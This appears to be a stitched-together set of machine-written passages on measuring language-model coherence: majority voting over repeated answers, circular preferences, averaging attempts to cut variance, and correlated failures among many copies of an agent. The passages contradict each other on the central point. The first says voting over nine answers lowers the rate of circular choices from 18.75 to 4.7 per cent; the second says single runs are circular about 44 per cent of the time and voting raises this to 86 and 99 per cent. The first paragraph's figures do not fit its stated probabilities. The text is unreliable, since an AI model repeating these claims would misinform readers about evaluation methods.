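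Other software asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer, so the vote is the appropriate unit. For the model that follows the order A, B, C with probability 0.75 on each pair, voting over nine answers per pair reduces the rate of circles from 18.75 per cent to 4.7 per cent, and voting over 25 reduces it to about 0.3 per cent. The human counterpart is a voting panel, which would choose in a circle whatever its size if its members came equally from Condorcet's three groups.

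Taking a majority vote over repeated answers makes a model's choices less coherent when its usual answers are circular. Suppose it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.75. About 44 per cent of single runs are then circular, compared with 86 per cent of majority votes with nine answers per pair and 99 per cent with 25.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's probabilities from up to 32 attempts at a science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. Using the average as the unit, rather than a single attempt, can therefore greatly lower a model's error incoherence. For example, if a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error incoherence is 75 per cent, but for an average of 32 attempts it is about 9 per cent.

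They add that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and try again. Researchers should therefore judge such an agent on single attempts, from the first action to the last.

A company may also run 1,000 copies of a model at once, for example to reorder stock for 1,000 shops. If each copy independently makes the right choice with a probability of 0.75, about 250 will get it wrong, and rarely fewer than 220 or more than 280. But if all the copies read the same misleading news story, they may all go wrong together. If that happens on a quarter of days, and every copy is right on the rest, each copy is still right three-quarters of the time. The researcher therefore has to measure how often the copies fail together, which she can't learn from testing one copy or from an average over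 many days.

Independent errors can also do harm. Too much stock in one shop may offset too little in another, but no opposite error makes up for a deleted customer database. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of deleting a database, the company should expect to lose about ten.

The closest human comparison for a group of model agents is a workforce of the same size, with its own rules and ways of catching mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that such rules may let an organisation pursue a goal more coherently than its members could alone, and that the same might be true of many models working together. If the agents can read one another's messages, the researcher has to test the whole group together, as Sasaki and Pratt did when they tested intact ant colonies as well as single ants.
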